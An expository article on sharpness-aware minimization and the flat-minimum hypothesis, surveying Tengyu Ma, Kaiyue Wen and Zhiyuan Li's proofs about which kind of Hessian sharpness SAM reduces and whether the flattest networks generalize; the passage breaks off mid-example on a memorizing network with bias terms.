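# Tengyu Ma's work on sharpness-aware minimization and flat minima

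## Flat minima, sharpness and the case for SAM

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a method for training neural networks. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as a small change to the usual training procedure, and it made image classifiers more accurate on pictures outside their training data. SAM is based on the older idea that, among the many parameter settings that fit the training data equally well, those that still fit it after small changes to the parameters should do better on new data.

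Tengyu Ma, a computer scientist at Stanford University, has studied with Kaiyue Wen and Zhiyuan Li whether flatness explains SAM's results. In an ICLR 2023 paper with Wen as first author, they proved which kind of sharpness SAM reduces. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) then showed on small networks that flatness cannot be the whole explanation.

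### Perfect fits that differ on new data

A neural network computes an output from an input and a long list of adjustable numbers, called its parameters. The training loss measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels on the training examples, for instance as an average squared error. Training lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the parameters a small step against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard version, estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. The goal is for the trained model to generalize, which means doing well on new data from the same source.

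Large networks can fit their training data even when the labels are random. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image network with about 1.65 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. Without any aids against overfitting, the network correctly classified every training picture and 85.75% of the test pictures. When they trained the same network again with random training labels, it still reached 100% on the training pictures but only 9.78% on the test pictures, about the same as guessing. So neither a network's size nor its training accuracy is enough to tell whether it will classify new pictures well.

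Even networks that fit the true labels perfectly can differ widely in test accuracy, as Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) showed in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*. They first trained networks to memorize random labels on distorted copies of the pictures, then continued from those parameters with the true labels. A ResNet18, a common image network, reached 100% training accuracy and 56.0% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way. From an ordinary random start, the same network reached 100% and 84.8%. After the bad start, SGD moved the parameters only a short distance, just far enough to fit the true labels. Data augmentation (training on altered copies of the pictures), weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the parameters) and momentum (carrying part of each step over into the next) each recovered most of the lost test accuracy. With any two of them together, the starting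 point made almost no difference.

Something other than the training loss must therefore distinguish good minima from bad ones, and the training method somehow influences which kind it reaches. It is still unsettled why a perfect fit to the training data so often does no harm, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) poses this as a puzzle.

### The flat-minimum hypothesis

One candidate for the missing property dates from the 1990s. In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* and the longer article *Flat Minima* (1997), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed searching for large connected regions of parameter space where the error stays roughly constant. Their argument is based on description length. If the error barely changes when a parameter moves a little, a few digits are enough to specify that parameter. A network in a flat region is therefore simple in the sense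 that it has a short description, and simple models should overfit less.

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) provided the best-known evidence for the hypothesis in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained six networks with both small batches of 256 examples and large batches containing a tenth of the training data, then measured sharpness by searching for the highest loss in a tiny box around each solution. A deep network trained on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, fitted over 99% of the training data with either batch size. Small batches gave 63.1% test accuracy and a sharpness of 12.8, while large batches gave 57.8% and 421.8. In the other five networks, large batches also led to lower test accuracy and higher sharpness.

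A much sharper solution can be only slightly less accurate. On handwritten digits, the large-batch solution was about 170 times as sharp as the small-batch one, and its test accuracy was 0.2 points lower. Batch size also affects training in ways other than the sharpness of the final solution, so these results show an association between sharpness and test accuracy without establishing its cause.

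### Measuring sharpness

The modern definitions use the Hessian, the matrix H of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so a small move δ away from parameters θ changes the loss by

L(θ + δ) − L(θ) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ.

The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. The top eigenvalue is the largest curvature, and the worst possible move of length ρ raises the loss by about ½ρ² times that eigenvalue. The trace is the sum of all the curvatures. If every parameter receives independent random noise of variance σ², the loss rises on average by about ½σ² times the trace. A minimum where millions of directions each curve slightly has a modest top eigenvalue but a huge trace. "Sharpness" below means the trace unless stated otherwise.

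For squared error, the trace takes a simple form at an interpolating model, meaning one that outputs the correct label on every training example. Write the loss over n examples as

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²,

where f(xᵢ) is the network's output on example i. Differentiating one squared term twice gives

2 ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ + 2 (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇²f(xᵢ).

Interpolation makes f(xᵢ) − yᵢ zero, so the second part vanishes. The trace of ∇f∇fᵀ is the squared length of ∇f, and therefore

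tr(H) = (2/n) Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖².

Wen and colleagues use this identity as a lemma. It means that an interpolating network is flat when its outputs on the training examples hardly respond to changes in the parameters. The formula includes only training inputs, so a small trace need not constrain the network on other inputs, and for some architectures it does not.

### The rescaling objection

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues raised a problem that appears even in a single artificial neuron. Let f(x) = a·relu(wx), where relu(z) is z for positive z and zero otherwise, and let there be one training example, x = 1 with label y = 1. For positive w, the neuron interpolates whenever aw = 1. The derivatives of the output with respect to a and w are w and a, so the identity gives a trace of 2(w² + a²).

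At a = w = 1 the trace is 4. At w = 10 and a = 0.1 the neuron computes the same function, because 0.1·relu(10x) = relu(x), but the trace is 2(100 + 0.01) = 200.02. The sharpness has grown fiftyfold without changing generalization, which depends only on the function.

Dinh and colleagues proved the general version for networks with one hidden layer of such neurons. Multiplying one layer's parameters by a constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant doesn't change the function, but it can push the top eigenvalue above any bound. The trace at a minimum is at least as large as the top eigenvalue, so it grows too. So for every network that generalizes well, there is an arbitrarily sharp network that computes the same function. The older definition by volume fails too, because it counts all minima as equally flat. In these networks, every minimum lies in a region of infinite volume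 with nearly constant loss.

Sharpness in general therefore cannot track generalization. But rescaling can only flatten this neuron's minimum so far. With w = t and a = 1/t, the trace is 2(t² + 1/t²), which grows without limit as t moves away from 1 but never falls below 4. The existence of arbitrarily sharp networks that compute the same function is not evidence against the flattest ones, which is why Wen and colleagues ask only whether all the *flattest* minimizers generalize well. Whether the trace has such a lower limit depends on the architecture. Dinh and colleagues also showed that when a network normalizes its weights, rescaling can flatten a minimum without limit as well as sharpen it.

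### The SAM update

Foret and colleagues turned the hypothesis into a practical algorithm. They began with a bound: with high probability, the loss on new data is at most the highest training loss within a distance ρ of the current parameters, plus a term that grows with the size of the parameters relative to ρ. SAM's stated objective is to make that highest nearby loss small. Finding the worst nearby point exactly would cost too much, so the algorithm approximates it with one step uphill:

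1. Compute the gradient g = ∇L(θ) on the current batch.
2. Move uphill to θ + ρg/‖g‖. The length ρ of this step is the perturbation radius.
3. Compute the gradient again at that point.
4. Go back to θ and apply the new gradient there: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + ρg/‖g‖), where η is the learning rate.

Each SAM update needs two gradient computations, while an SGD update needs one. To compensate, Foret and colleagues gave the runs without SAM twice as many passes over the data in their CIFAR comparisons, and SAM still had lower error. On ImageNet, a large photo benchmark, SAM lowered the best error rate of a 152-layer network from 20.3% to 18.4%. On CIFAR-10, it lowered a WideResNet's error from 2.2% to 1.6%. These were strong results in 2020. SAM's solutions were also flatter. In one WideResNet, the top eigenvalue at the end of training was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it.

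The algorithm that produced these numbers differs from the one the bound motivates in two ways. First, the exact derivative of the approximate objective includes a term for how the uphill step changes with θ. Foret and colleagues dropped this term for speed, and when they restored it in an initial experiment, performance got worse. Second, the bound concerns a single uphill step shared by the whole training set. In practice each small group of examples gets its own step, and smaller groups tended to give better generalization. Both differences make it hard to infer what SAM does from its objective.

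### Weak correlation in modern networks

If flatness explained SAM's gains, flatter models should tend to be better. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, using measures that avoid the rescaling objection. Their "adaptive" sharpness scales each parameter's perturbation to the parameter's size, so the neuron at w = 10 has the same sharpness as the neuron at w = 1.

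The correlation between sharpness and test error mostly disappeared. Among 56 vision transformers with ImageNet error rates from 21.8% to 37.2%, the rank correlation was near zero or negative. Under one version of the sharpness measure, the flattest models tended to have the highest error. Among 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on test sets where the copies' error rates ranged from 45% to 95%.

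One objection is that the ImageNet models had not fully fitted their training data and so were not at a minimum. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, flatter models generalized better. The relation did not hold across augmentation settings, where the correlation was 0.30 in one comparison and −0.36 in another. Sharpness correlated more strongly with the learning rate than with accuracy, and a high learning rate helps in some settings and hurts in others.

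Wen and colleagues attribute the missing correlation mainly to sharp models that generalize well. This explains only part of the evidence, because among the ImageNet models, the flattest did worst. However, nobody has shown that these were the flattest possible models for their architecture, and the one-sided question concerns only models that are. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports synthetic tasks where both sharp and flat models generalize perfectly, and proposes interpreting sharpness in terms of the complexity of the learned function.

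### Label noise and the trace

Ma had come to the subject differently, through training methods that reduce sharpness implicitly. In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) studied SGD with label noise, where the algorithm adds a fresh random +σ or −σ to each label in the batch at every step before computing the gradient.

Ordinary SGD stops at an interpolating model because the gradient is zero on every example. If a label is off by ε, the gradient is instead proportional to ε∇f, so the parameters keep jittering around the minimum. For small learning rates, the jitter settles at a variance of about λ/2 in each direction where the loss curves, with λ = ησ²/B for learning rate η, label noise variance σ² and batch size B. By the rule for random moves, this raises the loss on average by ½ · (λ/2) · tr(H), or λ/4 times the trace of the Hessian H. The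 parameters then drift slowly toward places with a smaller trace, where the jitter raises the loss less.

Damian and colleagues made this rigorous. From a start close to parameters with almost zero loss, and under smoothness conditions, the algorithm comes near a stationary point of L(θ) + λR(θ) with high probability and in a polynomial number of steps. The penalty R is a sum over the Hessian's eigenvalues h:

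R = Σ (h/4 + ηh²/16 + …).

As the learning rate η shrinks, R tends to a quarter of the trace. Their loss includes a factor of ½, so their trace is half of the one defined above. At larger learning rates, the later terms penalize the sharpest directions more heavily. The theorem does not guarantee that training finds the flattest minimizer, because a stationary point is any point where the penalized loss has almost no slope.

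They tested the theory by starting from minimizers that generalize badly. One ResNet18, trained on CIFAR-10 with the full data set at each step, had 100% training accuracy and 76% test accuracy. Another, prepared with the random-label trick of Liu and colleagues, had 48% test accuracy. Label-noise training escaped from both, matching the accuracy of ordinary SGD from the first start and coming within one point of it from the second. Test accuracy rose as the trace fell.

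That fits the flat-minimum hypothesis well, but a correlation between trace and accuracy during a run does not show that one causes the other. Liu and colleagues had recovered from the same kind of bad starting point with data augmentation and weight decay, neither of which is designed to find flat minima.

Damian and colleagues described SAM as a penalty on the top eigenvalue because, near a minimum, the highest loss within distance ρ depends on that eigenvalue. Label noise, by contrast, penalizes the trace at small learning rates. Their description applies to SAM's stated objective, but the update used in practice differs from that objective because it takes a single uphill step, drops a term and uses small batches. The description therefore leaves open which kind of sharpness the update reduces and whether that reduction is why SAM's solutions do better on new data.

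## How SAM reduces sharpness, and which kind

Wen, Ma and Li proved in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (2022) that the kind of sharpness SAM reduces depends on how many training examples each step uses. Full-batch SAM, which uses the whole training set at every step, lowers the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, while 1-SAM, which uses one random example, lowers its trace. Both theorems are about very small steps close to a perfect fit, so they may not hold in ordinary training.

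### Three notions of sharpness

The original case for SAM mixes three quantities. Each measures how much the loss rises at distance ρ from the parameters θ, where g is the gradient at θ:

- **Worst-direction sharpness** is the largest rise in any direction, the maximum of L(θ + ρv) − L(θ) over all v of length at most 1.
- **Ascent-direction sharpness** is the rise in the direction of the gradient, L(θ + ρg/‖g‖) − L(θ).
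- **Average-direction sharpness** is the average rise over random directions.

SAM's stated objective penalizes worst-direction sharpness, but the algorithm takes a single uphill step, which replaces this with ascent-direction sharpness. Foret and colleagues prove their generalization bound using average-direction sharpness, which is never larger than worst-direction sharpness. Taken at face value, the bound is a reason to minimize average-direction sharpness.

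Away from a minimum, worst-direction and ascent-direction sharpness are nearly equal, because both are about ρ‖g‖, where ρ is the perturbation radius and g is the gradient. At a minimizer the gradient is zero, so sharpness depends only on curvature. Worst-direction sharpness is then about ½ρ²λ₁, where λ₁ is the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, and average-direction sharpness is about ρ²/(2D) times the Hessian's trace, where D is the number of parameters.

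Ascent-direction sharpness is undefined exactly at a minimizer, where the gradient is zero. Very close to a minimizer, it is about ½ρ² times the curvature along the gradient. This curvature can be as low as the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian, because at some nearby points the gradient lies along the direction with the smallest nonzero curvature. As ρ shrinks, penalizing ascent-direction sharpness therefore favors minimizers whose smallest nonzero eigenvalue is small.

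Suppose a loss has three minimizers, each with two nonzero eigenvalues:

| Minimizer | Nonzero eigenvalues | Top eigenvalue | Lowest nonzero eigenvalue | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 and 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 4 and 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| C | 6 and 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 6.5 |

Penalizing worst-direction sharpness selects B, penalizing ascent-direction sharpness selects C, and penalizing average-direction sharpness selects A. C has the steepest direction of the three, so the ascent-direction penalty selects the minimizer that is worst under SAM's stated objective.

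These preferences appear only when training brings the penalized loss to within a small multiple of ρ² of its lowest value. The penalties are of order ρ² at a minimizer, so a larger optimization error would outweigh the differences in penalty between minimizers.

### Drift along the set of minimizers

A network with more parameters than training examples usually has a connected surface of minimizers. The loss is constant along this surface and rises perpendicular to it. Wen and colleagues divided full-batch SAM's path into two phases.

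In the first phase, SAM follows gradient flow, the path that gradient descent would take with infinitely small steps. After on the order of ln(1/ρ)/η steps, it is within a distance of order ηρ of the surface. Gradient descent would stop there, but SAM keeps moving because its uphill step has length ρ however small the gradient is.

To see where it goes in the second phase, write u = g/‖g‖ for the direction of the uphill step and expand the gradient at the uphill point:

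∇L(θ + ρu) = g + ρHu + ½ρ²∇(uᵀHu) + …

The derivative in the last term treats u as fixed. Now consider the "landing point", the place on the surface that gradient flow would reach from the current parameters. The three terms affect it differently:

1. The term g moves the parameters along gradient flow's own path, which doesn't change where that path ends.
2. The term ρHu points in the curved directions, perpendicular to the surface, so it causes no drift along the surface either. SAM sits slightly off the surface, which leaves a small remainder of order η²ρ² per step.
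3. The term ½ρ²∇(uᵀHu) is the slope of the curvature in direction u. It can point along the surface, and SAM moves against it, toward lower curvature.

If u is the top eigenvector, uᵀHu is the top eigenvalue, and the last term is ½ρ² times the gradient of λ₁. The sign of u makes no difference because u appears twice. At each step the landing point therefore moves by

−½ηρ² × (the part of ∇λ₁ that lies along the surface),

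plus smaller errors. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the factor ½ηρ² is 0.000125. A visible change in sharpness takes on the order of 1/(ηρ²) steps, which is 4,000 here, while ln(1/ρ)/η is only about 30. The theorem leaves the constants unspecified, so these are orders of magnitude.

SAM thus reduces λ₁ as it moves along the surface of minimizers, but its path could end at a local minimum of λ₁ rather than the smallest possible value. Wen and colleagues' proof that SAM minimizes worst-direction sharpness therefore adds the condition that the path converges to a minimizer of λ₁.

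### Why the gradient lines up with the top eigenvector

The derivation depends on u being the top eigenvector, but SAM's definition doesn't require this. The reason is easiest to see on a quadratic loss.

Start with one parameter x and the loss ½λx². The gradient is λx, so for positive x the uphill point is x + ρ and the update is x ← x − ηλ(x + ρ). The parameter can't settle at zero, because the ρ in the bracket does not shrink with x. Instead it ends up jumping between x and −x. Setting the new value to −x gives a distance from the minimum of

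x = ηρλ/(2 − ηλ).

For λ = 4, η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, this is 0.02/1.6 = 0.0125. From x = 0.0125, the uphill point is 0.0625, where the gradient is 0.25, so a step of 0.025 leads to −0.0125.

With several curved directions, each SAM update multiplies the gradient's component along a direction of curvature λ by

1 − ηλ − ηρλ²/‖g‖.

Minimizer B in the table has curvatures 4 and 3, with the same η and ρ. Only the bounce along the steeper direction, the top eigenvector, is stable. During that bounce, ‖g‖ is 4 × 0.0125 = 0.05. The multiplier is then −1 for the steeper direction, which keeps the bounce going, and −0.2 for the other, whose component shrinks fivefold at every step. SAM could also bounce along the direction of curvature 3, with ‖g‖ at about 0.026. But the multiplier for the steeper direction would then be about −2.4, so any component in that direction would more than double at each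 step until it took over.

Bartlett, Long and Bousquet (2022), in *The Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, independently proved this convergence on quadratics and bounded how long it takes. They posted their work shortly before Wen and colleagues. They also analyzed one SAM step on a general smooth loss, starting from the points where the bounce would be on the matching quadratic. The step consists of the bounce, a small error and a drift of

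−½ηρ² (1 + ηλ₁/(2 − ηλ₁))² ∇λ₁.

With λ₁ = 4 and η = 0.1, the squared bracket is about 1.56. It tends to 1 as the learning rate shrinks, which matches the drift Wen and colleagues derived. Bartlett and colleagues assumed the bounce in this calculation. Wen and colleagues proved that the alignment also arises on general losses and lasts through the second phase, with the gradient staying within an angle of order ρ of the top eigenvector. Their proof relies on the gradient following the quadratic rule near the surface, with an error of order ηρ² per step.

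SAM's update produces the alignment. Exact gradient descent on the ascent-direction loss, which the update approximates, would instead turn the gradient toward the eigenvector with the *smallest* nonzero eigenvalue. Replacing the worst direction with the gradient direction would by itself change which minimizers SAM favors, but dropping the term for how the uphill step changes with θ undoes that change. This may be related to the worse results that Foret and colleagues got when they restored the dropped term, although the full-batch theorem doesn't cover the small batches used in practice.

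### One example at a time

1-SAM draws one random example at each iteration and uses it for both the uphill step and the update. By the earlier formula for interpolating models, the Hessian of a single example's squared error is 2∇f∇fᵀ. This matrix has rank one, so the loss on that example curves only in the direction of ∇f. The matrix's top eigenvalue, lowest nonzero eigenvalue and trace all equal 2‖∇f‖².

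The example's gradient is 2(f − y)∇f, which also points along ∇f, up to sign, so the alignment that full-batch SAM reaches by bouncing is automatic. Each step moves the landing point in a direction that reduces the top eigenvalue of the chosen example's Hessian, which is also its trace. Over many steps, SAM therefore reduces the average of these traces, which is the trace of the full Hessian. The average of the top eigenvalues need not equal the full Hessian's top eigenvalue, because different examples can have different steepest directions.

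Wen and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − O(ρ), 1-SAM approaches the surface and then follows the downhill path of the trace along it, again over about 1/(ηρ²) steps. Label-noise training also penalizes the trace at small learning rates.

They illustrated the difference with a loss of four parameters,

L = F₁(x₁, x₂)x₃² + F₂(x₁, x₂)x₄²,

where F₁ and F₂ are positive and F₁ is the larger. The loss is zero wherever x₃ and x₄ are zero, and F₁ and F₂ set the two curvatures there. Full-batch SAM found the minimizer with the smallest F₁. Gradient descent on the ascent-direction loss found the one with the smallest F₂. 1-SAM, treating the two terms as two examples, found the one with the smallest F₁ + F₂.

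### Batches in between

Neither proof works for the batches people use with SAM in practice, which are larger than one example and much smaller than the training set. The Hessian of such a batch usually has rank above one, so the gradient isn't automatically aligned, and bouncing can't align it for every batch at once. Wen and colleagues give a counterexample with two quadratic losses whose Hessians have different top eigenvectors. If one batch has curvatures 2 and 1 along the two axes and the other has 1 and 2, the parameters would have to lie on the first axis to align the first gradient and on the second axis to align the second. A proof for such batches would need to describe how the gradient's direction is distributed during training.

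Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, approached this case with an approximation. They considered batches split into groups of m examples, where each group has its own uphill step. For a simplified SAM with an uphill step of ρg instead of ρg/‖g‖, the average motion follows the gradient of

L + (ρ/2)‖∇L‖² + (ρ/2m) tr(V),

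where V is the covariance matrix of the single-example gradients. Going from groups of 64 to groups of 16 makes the last term four times as strong. If the uphill step uses the full training set, the term disappears. Near a minimum of the log-likelihood losses common in classification, V is close to the Hessian, so the term acts roughly as a penalty on the trace.

Ordinary SAM showed a similar dependence on group size, though without a simple formula. When Luo and colleagues started SAM from one of the bad minimizers that Damian and colleagues had prepared, it escaped faster with smaller groups. They also note that SAM hardly improves generalization when the uphill step uses the full training set. The trace therefore looks like the more relevant measure for small groups, and the top-eigenvalue theorem applies to the full-training-set version, which few people have reason to use.

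### What the theorems assume

The full-batch theorem requires a loss with four continuous derivatives, which rules out ReLU networks because ReLU has a kink. The minimizers must form a smooth surface on which the Hessian has the same, maximal rank everywhere. The Hessian's top eigenvalue must also stay larger than the second along the path, or there is no single direction of greatest curvature to align with.

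The step sizes must also be small, with both η ln(1/ρ) and ρ/η close to zero. The second condition keeps the error, which is of order ηρ², below the smallest term in the quadratic rule, which is of order η²ρ. At η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the two quantities are about 0.30 and 0.5, so the worked example illustrates the scale of the effect but does not clearly meet the conditions. How small the quantities must be depends on the loss and the length of the run.

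The 1-SAM theorem does not restrict the ratio ρ/η, but it requires both ρ and η to be small. It also requires the output gradients of the training examples to be linearly independent and assumes the network outputs one number per example. A network with ten outputs trained on squared error can have a single-example Hessian of rank ten, and the alignment is then no longer automatic. Neither theorem covers momentum, weight decay or normalization layers.

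### SAM at realistic step sizes

At larger learning rates, SAM can limit sharpness in another way. Gradient descent is unstable around a minimum with ηλ₁ above 2, because each step overshoots by more than the last. Agarwala and Dauphin (2023), in *SAM operates far from home*, showed that for SAM with an uphill step of ρg the limit becomes

ηλ₁(1 + ρλ₁) = 2.

With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, SAM lowers the highest stable top eigenvalue from 20 to about 12.4. In a small network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10, the top eigenvalue of a closely related matrix settled near the predicted limit long before training reached a minimum. At small learning rates, SAM did not reduce the largest eigenvalues in their simplified model. This does not contradict Wen and colleagues, because their uphill step keeps its length near a minimum, while a step of ρg shrinks to zero.

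Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, extended the stability argument to small batches and the usual fixed-length uphill step. They call a minimum linearly stable if the expected loss stays bounded when SAM starts close to it on a linearized network. For batch size b and a bound Γ on the average gradient length, such minima satisfy

λ₁ ≤ (bΓ/(2ρη²))^(1/3).

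Doubling ρ lowers this ceiling by about 21%. The derivation assumes squared error, a nearly perfect fit, and a full-batch gradient that is negligible compared with the single-example gradients.

Deng and Pang then trained 900 image classifiers on CIFAR-100, covering two architectures, five batch sizes, five learning rates and 18 values of ρ. In all 50 combinations of architecture, batch size and learning rate, a larger ρ was associated with a lower top eigenvalue, significantly so in 49. In a separate comparison on a ResNet-18, the top eigenvalue was 290.51 with SGD and 166.59 with SAM. Across the grid, however, test accuracy tended to be higher where the theory allows sharper minima. Its rank correlation with the hyperparameter part of the ceiling, (b/(2ρη²))^(1/3), was about 0.91. This correlation doesn't isolate the effect of sharpness, because batch size, learning rate and ρ all varied,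 and some values of ρ were too large for good training.

SAM-trained networks often end up with lower top eigenvalues, but alignment may not be the main reason. In *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Luo, Truong and colleagues (2025) measured the alignment in a six-layer network on CIFAR-10. The uphill step was poorly aligned with the top eigenvector throughout training, and SAM did little to lower the top eigenvalue. When they added part of the top eigenvector to the uphill step, a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 77.4% to 78.3%, and both its top eigenvalue and its trace fell. Too little training time probably doesn't fully explain the poor alignment. Their image-classification runs of 200 passes in batches of 256 take about 39,000 steps on CIFAR-10, well above the 4,000 in the worked example, though the learning rate falls during the run.

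The direction of the uphill step matters. In *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay*, Han, Kleesiek and Kamp (2026) found experimentally that a step of the same length in a random direction gave about the same accuracy as SGD. In *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Chen and Zhou (2026) showed that, on a quadratic, the gradient at the uphill point is the local gradient with each component multiplied by 1 + ρλ/‖g‖, so it tilts toward the steeply curved directions. They proved that, far enough from the current parameters, the loss is higher along this tilted gradient than along the local one. Stepping against it therefore moves the parameters more directly away from the worst nearby point.

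In a ResNet-18, however, Chen and Zhou found that the tilted gradient often gave an inaccurate direction to that point, and its accuracy varied widely during training. In a two-parameter simulation, extra uphill steps could make the direction less accurate. Their alternative, XSAM, tests the loss in several directions within a plane and was more accurate than SAM in their experiments. SAM therefore optimizes its stated objective only roughly, even when each step improves on the local gradient.

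With more than one layer, SAM can also change the order in which a model relies on features, which sharpness at a minimizer cannot describe. Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, studied linear classifiers in which the weight on each input feature is a product of one parameter per layer. They used the logistic loss, which approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, so there is no surface of minimizers for SAM to drift along. With one layer, SAM and gradient descent converge to the same direction. With two layers, they can behave differently even on a single example with feature values 1 and 2. Gradient descent comes to rely on the larger feature, while SAM can rely on the smaller one first and shift to the larger one later. Moon and colleagues attribute this to the division by ‖g‖ in the uphill step, which amplifies the smaller features early in training. If SAM's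 loss goes to zero, its final direction matches that of gradient descent.

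## Whether the flattest networks generalize

Some neural networks reach the lowest trace that their architecture allows and still fail on almost every new input. Wen and colleagues proved this in a 2023 paper for small networks with bias terms, the adjustable constants that neurons add to their weighted inputs. They also proved that every flattest minimizer generalizes on the same task if the network has no bias terms and there are enough training examples. Whether flatness guarantees generalization therefore depends on the architecture.

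### One rule and four architectures

The inputs are lists of d numbers, each equal to 1 or −1, and all 2^d lists are equally likely. The label is the product of the first two numbers, y = x₁x₂, so the other d − 2 numbers are irrelevant. This is a version of the exclusive-or problem, which no linear function can solve.

The networks have one hidden layer of neurons and train on squared error. In the basic form with biases, the output is

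f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ relu(wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

where neuron j has input weights wⱼ, bias bⱼ and output weight aⱼ. The other three architectures each change one thing:

| Architecture | Change to the basic form | Do all flattest minimizers generalize? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Every bⱼ is zero | Yes |
| Biases | None | No |
| Simplified BatchNorm | Divides each neuron's output by its root mean square over the training set, then multiplies it by a learned factor γⱼ | Yes, for special training sets |
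| Simplified LayerNorm | Divides the list of neuron outputs for each input by its length | No |

BatchNorm and LayerNorm are standard ways to keep a network's internal values at a stable scale. The simplified versions don't subtract the mean or add a bias.

### Why a low trace helps without biases

For the architecture without biases, the theorem assumes a random training set of size n, with n at least of order d log(d/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, every flattest minimizer has an expected squared error on new data of at most order d/n, up to logarithmic factors. A prediction with the wrong sign has a squared error of at least 1, so the share of misclassified inputs has the same bound. Learning this rule with the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats a network as linear in its parameters, takes on the order of d² examples.

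The proof starts from the trace identity, which makes the trace twice the average squared length of ∇f over the training examples. When a neuron fires on an example, it contributes its own squared output plus d·aⱼ². Without a bias, the boundary between firing and silence passes through the origin. Given enough random examples, a fair share of them lies on each side of every such boundary, so no neuron can stay silent on nearly all of them. Up to constant factors, the trace is therefore

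Σⱼ (‖wⱼ‖² + d·aⱼ²) ≥ 2√d Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖|aⱼ|.

The sum Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖|aⱼ| measures the size of the network and doesn't change under rescaling. On these inputs the correct rule, x₁x₂, equals (|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|)/2. Two ReLU neurons can compute each absolute value, so four neurons with a sum of 2√2 can compute the rule for any d. (The proof tilts them slightly to keep the inputs off ReLU's kink.) The flattest minimizers can't have a higher trace than the flattest version of this network, so their sums also stay below a constant, however many neurons they have.

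A bound on the sum limits how well a network can match random labels. The Rademacher complexity, the standard measure of this ability, is then at most of order √(d/n). For networks with zero training loss, an existing theorem bounds the test error in terms of the square of this complexity, so the bound is of order d/n.

At d = 30 and n = 100, d/n is 0.3 before the unspecified constants and logarithms are included, so the theorem guarantees little at that size. The proof covers any labeling rule that some network without biases computes exactly with a bounded sum, and it works for Gaussian inputs and other symmetric distributions with light tails.

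Wu and Su had already proved a similar result in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), including the relation between trace and weights. Wen and colleagues learned of it only after posting their own paper, and they credit it there.

In *What Is the Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization?* (2023), Gatmiry, Li, Ma and colleagues showed that the flattest solutions can generalize in deep matrix factorization, where the model is a product of several matrices with no activation function between them. The task is to recover an unknown matrix from linear measurements of it. They assumed the restricted isometry property, which means that the measurements roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. Minimizing the trace of the Hessian is then approximately the same as minimizing the nuclear norm of the product, which is the sum of its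 singular values. A small nuclear norm favors low-rank matrices, so the flattest solution generalizes when the unknown matrix has low rank.

The mechanism resembles the one for ReLU networks without biases. With two square layers, the trace is roughly proportional to ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², and for a given product of the layers, the minimum of this sum is twice the product's nuclear norm. In both cases, flatness helps because it keeps a norm that limits complexity small.

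### Two equally flat networks with biases

Biases break the link between trace and complexity, because they let a neuron fire on a single training example. A bias acts like the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so the extended input has squared length d + 1. Let hⱼ be the output of neuron j on training example xᵢ. Summing over the neurons that fire,

‖∇f(xᵢ)‖² = Σⱼ [(d + 1)aⱼ² + hⱼ²] ≥ 2√(d + 1) Σⱼ |aⱼ|hⱼ ≥ 2√(d + 1) |f(xᵢ)|.

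The first inequality is a case of Cauchy–Schwarz: for each neuron, p² + q² is at least 2pq. An interpolating model has |f(xᵢ)| = 1 on every training example, so the trace identity gives

tr(H) ≥ 4√(d + 1).

At d = 30 the lower bound is 4√31, or about 22.3. A network reaches this bound if, on every training example, each firing neuron has hⱼ = √(d + 1)|aⱼ| and an output weight with the same sign as the label. These conditions don't restrict how many examples a neuron fires on, and two very different networks can meet them. Both use the scale r = (d + 1)^(1/4), which is about 2.36 at d = 30.

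**One neuron per training example.** For each training input xᵢ, the network has a neuron

r·relu(xᵢ·x − d + 1)

with output weight yᵢ/r. At x = xᵢ the product xᵢ·x is d, so the neuron's output is r and the network's output is yᵢ. Any other input differs from xᵢ in at least one coordinate, which lowers the product to d − 2 or less, and the neuron stays silent. This is a memorizing solution. With 100 different training examples at d = 30, it gives the right label on those 100 inputs and outputs 0 on the other 1,073,741,724. Wen and colleagues count an output of 0 as an error. Even if a coin flip decided these cases, the network would do no better than guessing.

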